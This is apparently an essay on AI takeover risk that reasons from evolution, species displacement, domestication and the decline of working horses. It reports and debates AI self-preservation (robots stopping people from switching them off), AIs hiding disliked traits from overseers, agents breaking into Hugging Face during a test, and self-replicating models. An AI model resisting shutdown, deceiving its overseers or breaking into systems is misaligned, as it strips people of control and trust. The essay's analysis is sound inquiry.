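Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they might retaliate. If the robot loses *c* on average by pressing the button, it gains overall only when *q* is greater than *c*. LeCun added that nobody sensible would build such a machine without safeguards, and that people could correct a bad objective, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell saw Facebook as a warning instead, because it had given a very powerful system the wrong objective in the first place.

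By this point the debate had moved from evolution to engineering. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher who took part, concluded that everything depended on whether people could make machines' objectives match human values. That problem remains even if machines have no survival instinct.

### Rank and displacement

LeCun also argued that if indirect reasons for seeking power were strong, orangutans would dominate. He mixes up two meanings of dominance. One is high rank within a group, which an animal has when other members give way to it over food or mates. The other is displacement, which happens when one species takes the land or food that another needs, until the other declines.

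Social dominance and ecological dominance can each occur without the other. Hens have a strict pecking order, but most of them live in sheds that people built. Grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels from most of England and Wales without any wish to outrank them. Grey squirrels make better use of acorns, and they carry a virus that kills red squirrels but rarely harms grey ones.

Orangutans are therefore weak evidence about displacement. A lack of interest in rank can't be the main reason they control no other species, because chimpanzees compete fiercely for rank and don't control any either. Both apes lack the means to control other species. Nobody knows what an ape with human technology and no interest in rank would do, but it would still need food and somewhere to live.

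The observation that the smartest people rarely hold power has a similar weakness. It concerns rank within one species, whose members have fairly similar abilities and live under shared laws. LeCun defines the apex species by its control over other species, but most of the evidence is about rank within a species.

The desire for rank can still contribute to expansion. A ruler may conquer land for glory, and a rich family may want a bigger house than its neighbours. But a farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat can wipe out its frogs without wanting to dominate anything.

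### How fast any species can grow

Selection might instead have given humans an unusually strong urge to have children, which could explain their expansion without any desire for rank. But every species, like the bacteria in broth, can multiply very fast until something stops it.

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin illustrated this with elephants, which he thought the slowest breeders of all known animals. He assumed that a pair has six young between the ages of 30 and 90. Readers found a mistake in his first total, and he later settled on nearly 19 million living descendants after 740 to 750 years. The exact date matters less than the pattern. If six young replace every pair, numbers triple each generation, and after 15 generations two elephants become

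2 × 3¹⁵ ≈ 29 million

Humans can also grow quickly. At 1% a year, 10,000 people would become 8 billion in

ln(8,000,000,000 / 10,000) / 0.01 ≈ 1,360 years

That growth requires only about 2.6 surviving children per woman, with 28 years between generations. Women in recent hunter-gatherer societies have averaged five or six births. *Homo sapiens* has existed more than 200 times as long as this growth would take.

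Something other than a weak urge to breed must have kept numbers down. Ecologists often describe such limits with the logistic equation:

growth per year = r × N × (1 − N / K)

Here *N* is the population, *r* is the growth rate of a small population and *K* is the carrying capacity. When *N* is far below *K*, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *N* approaches *K*, hunger, disease and conflict increase deaths or reduce births, and growth falls towards zero.

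Suppose the world could support 5 million hunter-gatherers. With an intrinsic growth rate (*r*) of 1% a year, a population of 10,000 would reach 4.5 million in about 840 years. Doubling *r* to 2% would cut this to about 420 years, but both populations would then level off at 5 million. Over 300,000 years, a stronger urge to breed would have made almost no difference to the size of the population, whereas farming raised the carrying capacity many times over.

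The real carrying capacity changed with the climate, and repeated disasters may have kept the population well below it. But people can't overcome disasters just by wanting more children, either. Reproductive selection helps explain why people filled the space that new tools and crops opened up, but not why they kept opening up more, since elephants also tend to fill whatever space they have.

### Fewer children, more resources

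Modern birth rates are a more direct test of what people want, because many families could now afford to raise far more children than they have. The United Nations estimates that women had about 2.2 children on average in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024. At that rate, 100 women would have 75 children, about 37 of them girls, and those girls would have about 28 children.

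Use of resources went the other way. The UN Environment Programme estimates that people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970, including crops, fuels, metal ores and gravel, and 106 billion in 2024. That is an increase from about 8 to 13 tonnes per person. The growth in the total breaks down as

2.2 (more people) × 1.6 (more per person) ≈ 3.5

Population growth was the larger factor, but the population grew largely because more children survived and adults lived longer, even as families got smaller. In South Korea, energy use per person rose more than twentyfold between 1965 and 2023, while the birth rate fell from about five children per woman to less than one.

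*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the transfer of power to AI, calls reproduction the primary "terminal goal" of humans, meaning the end that their other goals serve. This describes what people want poorly, though it may describe what natural selection favours. If people wanted to maximise offspring, they would have as many children as they could raise, and sperm banks would have far more volunteers than they needed. Selection gave people desires that used to lead to surviving children, such as those for sex, comfort and the respect of neighbours. Contraception lets people satisfy these desires without having children, and satisfying them often uses a lot of energy and land.

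Low birth rates may not last. The wish for a large family probably runs in families to some extent. The Amish, a religious community in North America, double in number about every 20 years. Modern contraception has been common for only two or three generations, too short a time for selection to have had much effect. But the past half-century shows that people can greatly expand their use of resources without trying to maximise offspring.

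Zador and LeCun are right that human desires have an evolutionary history. Even the desire for comfort and status probably evolved. An AI would not inherit such desires from ancestors, but it might acquire similar ones if selection acted on AI too.

### Does selection act on AI?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will act on AIs. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Companies already use many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works.

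Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish AIs, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own design at the expense of others. No selfish intention is necessary, just as a male lion that kills a rival's cubs need not know that this helps to spread his genes. For example, some companies might tell their AI agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. Agents with the looser rule have more options and may earn more. Suppose a fifth of agents start with it, and companies copy them 1.5 times as often as the rest. The ratio of loose to strict agents starts at 0.25, and after ten generations it is

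0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4

About 94% of agents would then have the looser rule. Ten generations might not take long, because people or other AIs can copy and modify software quickly.

The result depends on which agents companies copy. If courts and customers punished lawbreaking enough that companies copied agents with the looser rule only two thirds as often as the others, just 0.4% of agents would have that rule after ten generations. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point in their main objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have often selected for obedience. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but people can select for almost any trait they can recognise.

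Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction. Engineers decided how GPT-5 would differ from GPT-4, and they can make large changes at once or borrow ideas from unrelated systems. This makes AI development less like natural selection, in which organisms compete in the wild and leave slightly altered copies of themselves. Domestication doesn't make AI safe, however, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing.

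Hendrycks would reply that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete too, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and even its makers don't understand its workings well. An AI's failures can also be harder to notice than a plane crash, because a user may be quite happy with an AI that is misleading them. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

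An AI might also work out which traits people dislike and hide them. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would do this to protect itself only if it were already selfish, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. This is a fair criticism of an explanation based on selection. But an AI could protect itself to achieve some other goal, as Russell's coffee robot does, and their paper deliberately leaves out that possibility.

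The dispute continued in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the first with domestication and the second with "going feral". Both sides think feral AI would be dangerous, but Boudry thinks it is much further off than the others do.

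In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour. If an AI does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that copying alone is not evolution, but it could let evolution begin outside human control.

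In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years. He argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving someone, because its future copies don't depend on the deception. He adds that it would do nothing without a request. He still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

But an AI can do a great deal of harm once it receives a request. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. That supports Russell's point better than Hendrycks's, since the agents didn't need an evolved urge to survive.

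Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, giving arithmetic problems to groups of 20 AI agents that used the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged agents for each piece of text but did not fine mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents there had evolved instructions to answer without showing any working.

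Nobody told the agents how the markets worked or asked them for wrong answers. The experiment therefore supports Hendrycks's view that selection can produce bad behaviour without anyone intending it. But it also supports Boudry and Friederich, because people set the rules that determined which agents spread. Neither market produced an urge to survive or dominate, though 25 rounds of changing instructions is a very limited test.

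More capable AIs might direct their own evolution. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that small language models can reproduce with inherited variation, and that selection makes them better at it. It suggests that large models would be more likely to modify themselves and pass on the changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with deliberate design. Boudry and Friederich argue that AIs designing their own successors would not be under blind selection, so there would be no particular reason to expect selfishness. But AIs would then be doing the selecting, and whether they selected for obedience to humans would depend on their goals.

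## Do humans displace other species as a side effect of their goals?

A farmer who wipes out frogs by draining a marsh usually has nothing against them. Some writers on AI safety think that most human harm to other species happens this way, and that an AI could harm people similarly, without hatred or an evolved urge to dominate. In a 2018 talk, the physicist Max Tegmark said that humans wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter and had different goals, not because they hated rhinos.

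This pessimistic reading of human history has four steps:

1. People want many different things.
2. Most of these things take land, energy or materials.
3. Other species lose those resources, though hardly anyone wishes them harm.
4. So any highly capable agent, with almost any goals, would do the same to weaker ones.

Evidence on land use and species loss can test the first three steps. The fourth step needs a separate argument, because evidence about one species can't show what agents with very different goals would do.

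### Instrumental convergence

That argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would all find resources and power useful. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took great care, even a chess-playing robot would stop people from switching it off, as Russell's coffee robot does, and would try to gather resources. Both would help it win more games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed several aims that would serve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources.

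Agents can come into conflict over resources even if their goals are compatible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if painting takes 60 units of energy, cutting takes 70 and only 100 are available, they can't both finish.

Grace also describes exceptions. An agent has little reason to gather resources if its goals are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. For example, someone who mainly wants to win the current timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating money for better chess-playing. Omohundro's robot is therefore dangerous only if it cares about more than the current game. An agent may also pursue its goal in a limited way. A thermostat keeps a room warm but doesn't build a mining empire to pay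 for the heating, and Grace places humans somewhere between the thermostat and an agent that would.

Instrumental convergence is also a claim about what would be useful to an agent, and agents don't always do what would be useful. Most people would find their neighbour's savings useful but don't steal them, because they fear the law or care about the neighbour.

### How people use land

Land is the easiest of these resources to measure. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives these areas for 2023:

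| Use | Million hectares | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 3,200 | 25% |
| Cropland | 1,600 | 12% |
| Forest | 4,050 | 31% |
| Deserts, ice, built-up areas and other land | 4,150 | 32% |

Buildings and roads take up much less land than farms. Most estimates are between 1% and 3% of total land, depending on what counts as built-up.

Farming takes up 44% of the world's land, excluding ice and barren land, up from less than 4% a thousand years ago, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). People have significantly altered about 75% of land environments, a broader measure that includes land they have changed without farming it, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*.

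Ecologists often estimate how many species an area can support with the formula

number of species = c × area^z

where c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z is often around 0.25. If people convert half of a habitat, the share of species it can still support is 0.5^0.25, or 84%. If they convert nine tenths, the share is 0.1^0.25, or 56%. The formula is only a rough guide, since it treats the converted land as useless to every species and ignores where each one lives. But it shows how many small decisions to clear land can add up to a large loss that nobody intended.

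### What threatens other species

The Red List includes a written justification for each species' status. For *The greatest threats to species*, Hogue and Breon (2022) read the justifications for a random sample of 2,155 threatened species and recorded the main threat to each. If a species had two main threats, each counted as half.

| Main threat | Share of threatened species | Is the harm usually incidental? |
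|---|---|---|
| Habitat destruction | 71.3% | Yes |
| Overexploitation, such as hunting and fishing | 7.4% | No |
| Invasive species and diseases | 6.8% | Yes |
| Pollution | 4.7% | Yes |
| Climate change and weather | 1.8% | Yes |
| More than two main threats, or other causes | 8.0% | Unclear |

The incidental causes add up to about 85%. "Incidental" means only that the harm was not the aim. A company may know which animals live in a forest and clear it anyway.

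The 85% is also a share of threatened species, so a snail from a single valley counts as much as a whale that once lived in every ocean. The figure may not hold for all life, because Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on earth* (2025) reports that the Red List has assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals.

The best current ranking of causes gives a larger role to exploitation. In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) gathered 163 studies that each compared at least two causes of recent decline, then ranked the causes as a league ranks teams from their matches. Changes in land and sea use came first and direct exploitation second, though the difference between them was not statistically significant. Pollution was third. Climate change and invasive species did significantly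 less damage than the top two. On land, habitat change was clearly ahead of exploitation, but in the sea exploitation came first. Nearly 30% of the comparisons went against the overall order.

The two results differ partly because Jaureguiberry and colleagues included shrinking populations and damaged ecosystems, as well as extinction risk. They also counted logging as exploitation, whereas Hogue and Breon counted a species as overexploited only if people were taking that species. This difference matters for judging what people intended. NRDC, an American environmental group, describes a 2016 count in which overexploitation affected 6,241 species. Its examples include the Bornean wren-babbler, a small forest bird that loggers harm incidentally when they cut down trees.

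Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022) argue in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter* that such rankings have little practical use in conservation and could mislead policymakers. This is a reason for caution when using the rankings to decide what to protect, but a weaker objection to using them to find out how much harm is incidental.

Incidental harm also seems to explain most recorded extinctions since 1500. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups*, describes a study of 912 extinct species by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens. Most had lived only on islands, where invasive species such as rats, pigs and goats were the most common cause of extinction. Rats arrived as stowaways, and people released goats for meat. On continents, habitat loss was the most important cause. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions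 of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 76% of the 102 genera that have died out since 1500 also lived only on islands.

### Animals that people kill on purpose

Tegmark's rhino is a poor example of a side effect, because poachers kill rhinos for their horns. According to allAfrica's *The Near-Extinction of Rhinos Is At Risk of Being Normalised*, about half a million rhinos lived in Africa and Asia a century ago, and about 27,000 are left. Habitat loss contributed, but it can't explain some of the recent declines. AP's *The world’s black rhino numbers have increased* reports that the Javan rhino fell from about 76 animals to 50 entirely because of poaching. South Africa's rhino population fell from 20,711 in 2010 to 14,389 in 2024 (Ncube, 2026, *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection*), then grew by nearly 5% in 2025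 (Bega, 2026, *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025*).

Tegmark is still right that hatred has little to do with it. Poachers want the horn, which is made of the same material as fingernails and grows back if it is cut carefully. Rangers therefore remove horns to give poachers less reason to kill rhinos. Ncube reports that dehorning was one of several measures at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, where poachers killed 198 rhinos in 2024 and 63 in 2025. Over the same period, losses in Kruger National Park rose from 88 to 175, so some of the gangs may have moved there. Rhinos would be safer if people wanted nothing from them, but the frogs in the marsh are in danger even though people have no use for them.

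Like rhinos, whales were killed deliberately, because whalers wanted their oil and meat. People also target thousands of less famous species. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, found that people hunt, fish or collect 14,663 of 46,755 vertebrate species, or 31%. Red List assessors consider this use a threat to 39% of those 14,663 species. Food is the most common purpose for fish, but people take more species of land animals for the pet trade than for food.

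People have also deliberately tried to eliminate some species. Between 1888 and 1909, Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Ranchers and governments in the United States eliminated wolves from nearly all of the country outside Alaska. Hogue and Breon give no separate figure for such campaigns, but the Red List classifies persecution under the same heading as hunting, so these campaigns should account for at most part of the 7.4%.

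Even these killings served another goal, since the farmers wanted wool and mutton. They are closer than the drained marsh to what worries Carlsmith about power-seeking AI. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist cleanup, whereas an agent with plans might. Tasmanian farmers first took land for sheep, which harmed many animals incidentally, and then went after the species that seemed to threaten the flock. An agent that starts out indifferent to others may attack them once they get in its way.

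### Do human goals vary enough?

The fourth step treats human history as a test of many different goals, but human goals are similar. Nearly everyone wants food, comfort, safety and the respect of other people, because all humans share the same recent ancestors and much the same bodies. Eight billion people are therefore not eight billion independent tests, just as twenty related parrot species are not twenty independent tests of the value of a large brain. Grace describes human values as a region in a much larger space of possible values, and human history can't show what happens when goals fall outside that region.

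A defender could reply that instrumental convergence follows from the fact that most projects need resources, no matter who undertakes them, so it doesn't depend on a sample. This is a good reply, but it means the abstract argument supports the fourth step and human history only illustrates that step.

Land use raises a similar problem for the first two steps, because so much land serves a single goal. Our World in Data estimates that 87% of grazing land is for meat and dairy, and that 50% of cropland grows food for people and 38% grows animal feed. Grazing land is about two thirds of farmland and cropland the other third, so the share that produces food is

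(2/3 × 0.87) + (1/3 × 0.50) + (1/3 × 0.38) ≈ 0.87

Food production takes up about seven-eighths of farmland. The largest cause of habitat loss is therefore the need for food, which everyone shares, rather than the variety of human ambitions.

But food is also a good example of instrumental convergence. People need to eat whatever their goals are, just as a machine would need electricity. People use far more land for food than they need to survive. Livestock take up 80% of farmland, counting the land used to grow their feed, but provide only 17% of the world's calories and 38% of its protein. People use much of that land because they like meat and milk, though some of it is too dry or steep for crops.

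### Wants that people can satisfy

A person can eat only so much, so demand for food need not grow forever. The population and its wants grew between 2001 and 2023, but FAO reports that farmland shrank by about 2% while the value of what each hectare produced rose by more than 60%.

However, the total includes a change that is bad for wildlife. Pasture shrank by 150 million hectares, but cropland grew by about 80 million. Cropland expanded by 75 million hectares in Africa, 25 million in South America and 20 million in South-East Asia, and shrank in North America and parts of Europe. The regions that gained cropland include tropical forests with many species that live nowhere else. The desire for status is also hard to satisfy, because building more can't give everyone a bigger house than their neighbours.

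Bostrom has argued that even a limited goal can lead to unlimited demand for resources, because an agent can always try to make success more certain. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing, and each backup system halves the remaining chance. The first backup raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by about 0.6. An agent that cares only about success will keep adding backups for as long as it can. If it considers the resources used by each backup as bad as losing one percentage point of success, it will stop after three. People usually stop early because time and money are scarce and they have other things to do. An agent with one limited goal might not stop early unless it also cared about the resources it used.

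### Displacement without goals

Organisms can also displace others without having goals. *Evolutionary Footprint* (Genissel, Robert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to measure how one "driver" changes the evolution of other species, and its examples of drivers are humans, a population of beavers and an ice age. A beaver dam floods a meadow and drowns the trees, though the beaver probably doesn't intend to make a pond. Captive beavers will pile sticks on a loudspeaker that plays the sound of running water. Algae don't plan, but when fertiliser washes into a lake, they multiply and die, and the bacteria that consume them use up the oxygen that fish need.

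Growth might therefore explain displacement better than planning does. If so, the pessimistic reading loses some of its support, because humans would be doing what any successful organism does. That would hardly be reassuring, since a newcomer could then displace others without wanting anything.

But growth can't fully explain how humans displace other species. Normally hunger limits the damage a predator does. A lynx that eats most of the hares in a forest starts to starve, lynx numbers fall, and the hares recover. Rhino poachers live on food from farms, so they don't starve when rhinos become scarce, and scarcity can even raise the price of a horn. Darimont and colleagues add that when one species collapses, people turn to others. They compared people with 19 other predators over the same areas and found that people take roughly 5 to 300 times as many vertebrate species.

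Planning can also reduce the damage. Cropland per person fell by about 20% between 2001 and 2023 as farmers got more from each hectare. If they had increased food production only by farming more land, they would have destroyed far more habitat.

### A narrower version of the argument

The evidence supports the claim that people do most of their damage to other species without aiming to, at least on land, but not the claim that an agent with almost any goals would do the same. A more defensible claim is that a capable agent will tend to displace weaker ones as a side effect if its goals keep requiring more resources, it can get those resources, and it gives little weight to whoever loses them.

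Humans have often met all three conditions, though the land and whales they now protect show that the last one can change. Not every agent has to meet them for the damage to be severe. Suppose 20 people could each drain the last pond where a species of frog breeds, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that the pond survives is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Although each person would probably leave the pond alone, the frogs would probably lose it unless something stopped the few who wouldn't.

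## Why do some animals thrive under human dominance?

When a farmer drains a marsh, the frogs die out, but the cattle that later graze there do well. Apart from species that people protect for their own sake, animals usually do well alongside humans because people find them useful, tolerate or overlook them, or are unwilling to spend the money or effort needed to get rid of them.

| Why the animal does well | Examples | What could end its safety |
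|---|---|---|
| People find it useful | Chickens, cattle, dogs | A cheaper substitute |
| People tolerate or overlook it | House sparrows, street pigeons | A campaign against it, or a change in how people live |
| Removing it costs too much | Rats, cockroaches, emus | A cheaper way to remove it |

A species can move from one row to another. Street pigeons descend from birds that people kept for meat, and Lewis and colleagues report that recent populations of wild pigs in Canada, Brazil and Sweden came from farms.

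### Animals that people tolerate

A commensal species is a wild species that lives off human settlements. House sparrows, for example, nest in roofs and eat spilled grain, and there may be more than a billion of them.

How people treat an animal can change quickly. In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows because the birds ate grain. Crowds banged pots to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion, and the campaign killed hundreds of millions. But sparrows also eat insects, a benefit that hadn't protected them because officials didn't know about it. Crop pests multiplied, and in 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests.

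Tolerated animals can also decline without a campaign against them. The European Union has lost about half its house sparrows since 1980, or nearly 250 million birds, probably in part because modern farming leaves them less food.

### Emus, rats and the cost of removal

In late 1932, about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat farms around Campion in Western Australia. The government sent an artillery major and a few soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The birds scattered when the shooting started, and a gun mounted on a truck was useless because the truck couldn't keep up with them over rough ground. By the time the army gave up in December, the major claimed 986 kills, about 5% of the emus, from 9,860 rounds.

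Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, uses this campaign to argue against the idea that a superintelligent AI would easily overpower people. Cegłowski tells it as a joke, in which the emus adopt guerrilla tactics and Australia never recovers. His serious point is that people with modern weapons can fail against much less intelligent animals, so an AI might fail against people.

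Although the campaign is good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory in a particular fight, it doesn't show that emus were safe. Two years later, hunters claimed bounties on about 57,000 emus in six months, and farmers put up fences. People had already wiped out smaller kinds of emu on King Island and Kangaroo Island in the early nineteenth century. Emus survived on the mainland because it is enormous and farmers wanted to save their wheat, not exterminate the birds.

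*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by MIRI, an AI risk research institute, argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they have traps, poison and birth control.

But pests adapt too, through natural selection. Rats resistant to the poison warfarin turned up in Scotland in 1958, about a decade after people started using it. Manufacturers put glucose in cockroach bait, and some cockroach populations evolved to find glucose bitter. People responded with stronger poisons and different sugars, and rats and cockroaches are still common.

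Where people have been willing to pay, they have often won. On South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, helicopters dropped poisoned bait over about 1,000 square kilometres and eliminated the rats, at a cost of around £10 million. At the same price per square kilometre, treating England would cost

130,000 × £10,000 = £1.3 billion

A government could afford that, but nobody wants poison scattered over towns and farms, and new rats would arrive by ship. A more selective method could change this. In 2018, researchers in London wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito using a gene that spreads rapidly and makes females sterile. MIRI's argument therefore looks right about the long run, but that can mean thousands of years, since people and rats have competed for grain for about as long as granaries have existed.

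### How domestication works

Chickens, cattle and dogs are safe from extermination because people want more of them. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl*, a study of the wild ancestor of chickens, defines domestication as the genetic and physical changes animals undergo in response to living under human supervision. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* adds that selection for tameness probably came first. Animals that panicked near people would have bred less in captivity, even if nobody deliberately chose the calm ones.

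Breeders can estimate how fast a trait will change with a simple formula:

change per generation = heritability × selection difference

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. The selection difference is how far the chosen parents are above the average. Suppose a herd averages 4 out of 10 for tameness, the farmer breeds only from animals averaging 6, and heritability is 0.3. The selection difference is 2, so the next generation should average about 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points higher, or 4.6. If the farmer keeps choosing parents two points above each generation's average, the herd reaches 7 after five generations.

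The same method works for yield. In a Canadian experiment published in 2014, researchers gave the same feed to a breed of chicken unchanged since 1957 and to a commercial breed from 2005. At eight weeks the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2.

Selection on this scale requires control over breeding. Farmers decide which males mate, castrate most of the others, and often use artificial insemination. Most commercial turkeys are now so broad in the breast that they can't mate naturally. If people stopped inseminating the hens, these turkeys would die out within a generation.

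### Do domestic animals have smaller brains?

Domestic animals usually have smaller brains for their size than their wild ancestors, but recent studies disagree about how much smaller and why. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, scanned 92 adult skulls and found that mainland European pigs had brains 18% smaller than those of hunted wild boar. Pigs had been thought to show an extreme reduction of 30–40%. When the researchers compared hunted boar with each mainland breed separately, the difference was not statistically significant, possibly because the groups were small, with only six skulls from one breed.

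Relative to body size, dogs' brains are more than 24% smaller than wolves'. In *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, Garamszegi and Kolm (2024) asked whether this was unusual for the dog family. They used the family's other species to predict how large a dog's brain should be, then compared the prediction with 11 ancient breeds. Eight breeds fell within the expected range, while the akita, the Alaskan malamute and the chow chow had smaller brains than expected. The raccoon dog, a wild species that hibernates, was the clearest exception in the family.

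The usual explanation is that a farm animal doesn't have to find food, escape predators or compete for mates, so it doesn't need a brain that uses as much energy. Cucchi and colleagues also suggest that breeding for fast growth and large litters could divert energy from the brain. In that case, the brain would shrink because people wanted more meat, even if smarter pigs were just as easy to keep.

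Some of the reduction in relative brain size may come from breeding for larger bodies, since the ratio falls when the body grows and the brain doesn't. This seems to partly explain the change in mink. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* reports that farmed mink lost up to 29% of their relative braincase volume, and that mink living wild again regained most of it. Their bodies got smaller, while their braincases hardly grew. Australia's feral pigs, by contrast, still have brains about 14% smaller than those of wild boar after about 200 years in the wild. Cucchi and colleagues suspect that drought and scarce food kept them small.

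A smaller brain doesn't always mean worse problem-solving, but there is some direct evidence that dogs are worse at it than wolves. In 2015 the psychologist Monique Udell gave wolves and dogs a closed box with sausage inside. Eight of ten wolves opened it within two minutes, compared with one of 20 dogs. The dogs spent more time looking at people, which is a sensible strategy for an animal that people usually feed.

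There are perhaps 250,000 wolves in the world and several hundred million dogs. Dogs are more than a thousand times as numerous as wolves, their close relatives, even though they seem worse at solving problems alone. This is because people fed and bred dogs for their usefulness and shot wolves for killing sheep, not because dogs have smaller brains.

### Are numbers success?

About 27 billion chickens are alive at any one time, far more than any wild bird species. If success is measured by population, hardly any land vertebrate has done better. Livestock also outweigh humans in total mass.

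Chickens look less successful when judged by how they live rather than by how many there are. A chicken can live for six years or more, but farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks. People kill more than 75 billion chickens a year. In a 2008 British study of about 51,000 meat chickens, more than a quarter walked badly at around 40 days old and 3% could barely walk, largely because of breeding for rapid growth. A hen in a standard American battery cage has about 430 square centimetres of space, less than the area of a sheet of printer paper. Hatcheries in most countries kill the male chicks of egg-laying breeds on the day they hatch, because they lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

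Natural selection favors genes that leave more surviving copies, however badly the animals carrying them live. Chickens' genes have spread enormously. But people who worry that humans could end up like animals under human rule are unlikely to be comforted by the prospect of a large human population.

Usefulness also protects only the kind of animal that people want. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a large wild ox that once lived across much of Eurasia and North Africa. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, but the last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627. The aurochs died out partly because farmers had taken its land for crops and for cattle, which ate the same grass. In 2021 the palaeontologist Ana Balcarcel and colleagues found that cattle have brains about a quarter smaller than those of aurochs, relative to body size, so here too the smaller-brained animal multiplied.

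### What happened to working horses

For a long time, better machines meant more work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on automation, describes how a new railway cut daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But trains brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses took them the rest of the way. In England, the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

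Petrol engines were different because they could eventually do almost everything a horse could. Cars and lorries replaced horses in towns first. The US census counted about 3.2 million horses outside farms in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920. Farm horses followed, according to Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, and Southeast AgNet (2026), which gives the matching figures for tractors:

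| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 246,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | about one for every four farms |
| 1954 | 4.8 million (4.1 million in the farm census) | 4.7 million |

By 1958 fewer than 3.4 million horses and mules were left on farms, a fall of 87% in 38 years.

Surprisingly little of the early decline came from slaughter. Csorba reports that the herd shrank by 314,000 in 1940, while federally inspected slaughterhouses killed about 19,000 horses and mules, or 6% of that number. The figure rose to 49% by 1956, mostly for pet food. Farmers could shrink the herd just by breeding fewer foals. If 5% of horses die each year and foals replace only 2%, the herd falls by 3% a year, and after 20 years

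26 million × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 14 million

which is close to the real number for 1940.

A horse can stop being worth keeping even if it works as well as ever. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or do 5 ton-miles of haulage (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or do 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles for every acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. A farmer who already has both can get more done by having the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. Economists say the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. But if those 10 ton-miles earn 50 cents and the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

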